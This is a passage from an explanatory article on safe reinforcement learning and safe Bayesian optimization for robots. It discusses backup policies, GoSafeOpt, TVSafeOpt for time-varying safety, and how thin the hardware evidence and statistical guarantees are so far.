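3. Try a policy from outside the verified set. If the system reaches the edge of the states from which a backup policy is known to work, switch to that backup.

If the third stage ends without a switch to the backup, the new policy becomes a starting point for further expansion. In the example, the backup would take over during a trial at a gain of 3, while a trial at 5 would run to completion and give the agent access to the second region. The agent no longer has to show in advance that the new policy is safe, but it must be able to recover from any state that policy leads to. Baumann and colleagues tested the method on a real Furuta pendulum, which swings from a rotating arm. A later version of their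 paper corrects a minor error in the published method.

The number of experiments needed to learn which states are recoverable can grow exponentially with the combined dimensions of states and policies, and more than three dimensions is already difficult (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022, *Scalable Safe Exploration for Global Optimization of Dynamical Systems*). The second stage also requires the robot to start from any safe state the algorithm chooses. The backup also has to take over in time. A robot that moves at 1 m/s and reads its sensors 20 times a second travels 5 cm between readings, so it could cross the edge before the next one.

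Sukhija and colleagues reduce the number of experiments their algorithm, GoSafeOpt, needs by assuming that the next state depends only on the current state and the policy. Under this assumption, a policy that completes a safe run is also safe from every state it passed through, so a single run provides backups for many states. This let them apply GoSafeOpt to a real robot arm with seven joints, where it found much better policies than methods that only expand locally.

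The shortcut works for a limit that applies at each moment, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle, but not for a budget on total cost. With a budget of 10, an interrupted policy might incur a cost of 6 and the backup 7, so the run would exceed the budget even though each part is within it.

### Safety that changes over time

The methods so far assume that an action's safety doesn't change over time, but brakes wear out and weather changes. SafeOpt never discards its tightest safety bounds, so if conditions change, old bounds can become false without the agent detecting it.

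*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) introduces TVSafeOpt, an algorithm that relies less on evidence as it ages. The designer specifies how much safety could change in one time step. The algorithm widens every old interval by that amount, combines it with the latest estimate, and keeps an option only if it would still be safe after the largest possible drop in the next step. For example, if an option has a lower bound of 1.2 and safety can fall by 0.1 per step, the option leaves the verified set at the twelfth step unless new evidence arrives.

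An agent must therefore keep measuring to maintain its map. If a rover needs more than twelve steps to tour its safe region, some measurements expire before it returns. This weakens the case for mapping everything first, because the agent might never finish.

In a synthetic test, the seed option that Li and colleagues used sometimes became unsafe. SafeOpt kept treating it as safe, while TVSafeOpt removed it from the safe set. In a simulation of three gas compressors, TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained far fewer unsafe decisions than SafeOpt's but also covered less of the truly safe region. TVSafeOpt stops if its safe set becomes empty. That may be acceptable for an experiment, but a drone in flight would need a backup. The guarantee also depends on the designer correctly setting the assumed rate of change and the other constants.

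### The systems tested so far

Much of the evidence comes from simulations, including all the tests on Martian terrain. Tests on real systems include the spinal stimulator, the remote-controlled race cars, the pendulum and the robot arm. Tokmak and colleagues also tuned a real Furuta pendulum over 30 iterations without a violation. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* reports that researchers have used a safe method based on Lipschitz bounds to tune a car's lateral controller.

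Several of these tests tuned only a few parameters. Tokmak and colleagues tuned two on the real pendulum. In simulation, they trained neural-network policies with ordinary reinforcement learning, then changed the environment, for example by adding wind. The safe method then learned a constant correction to each action. This improved the reward in all six environments without a violation, but the safe method learned at most eight parameters. The race cars are a harder test because they used neural networks and had to react quickly.

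The hardware tests also include too few runs to confirm a low probability of failure. A guarantee with δ = 0.01 means that at most one learning run in a hundred should contain a violation. If the true rate were one in two, three runs would all be free of violations 12.5% of the time. To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 300 independent runs without a violation. Simulations can provide that many, and Fiedler and colleagues used them to expose the problem with fixed values of β. But even one run can reveal a problem, as when the SNO-MDP baseline entered an unsafe state on simulated Martian terrain.
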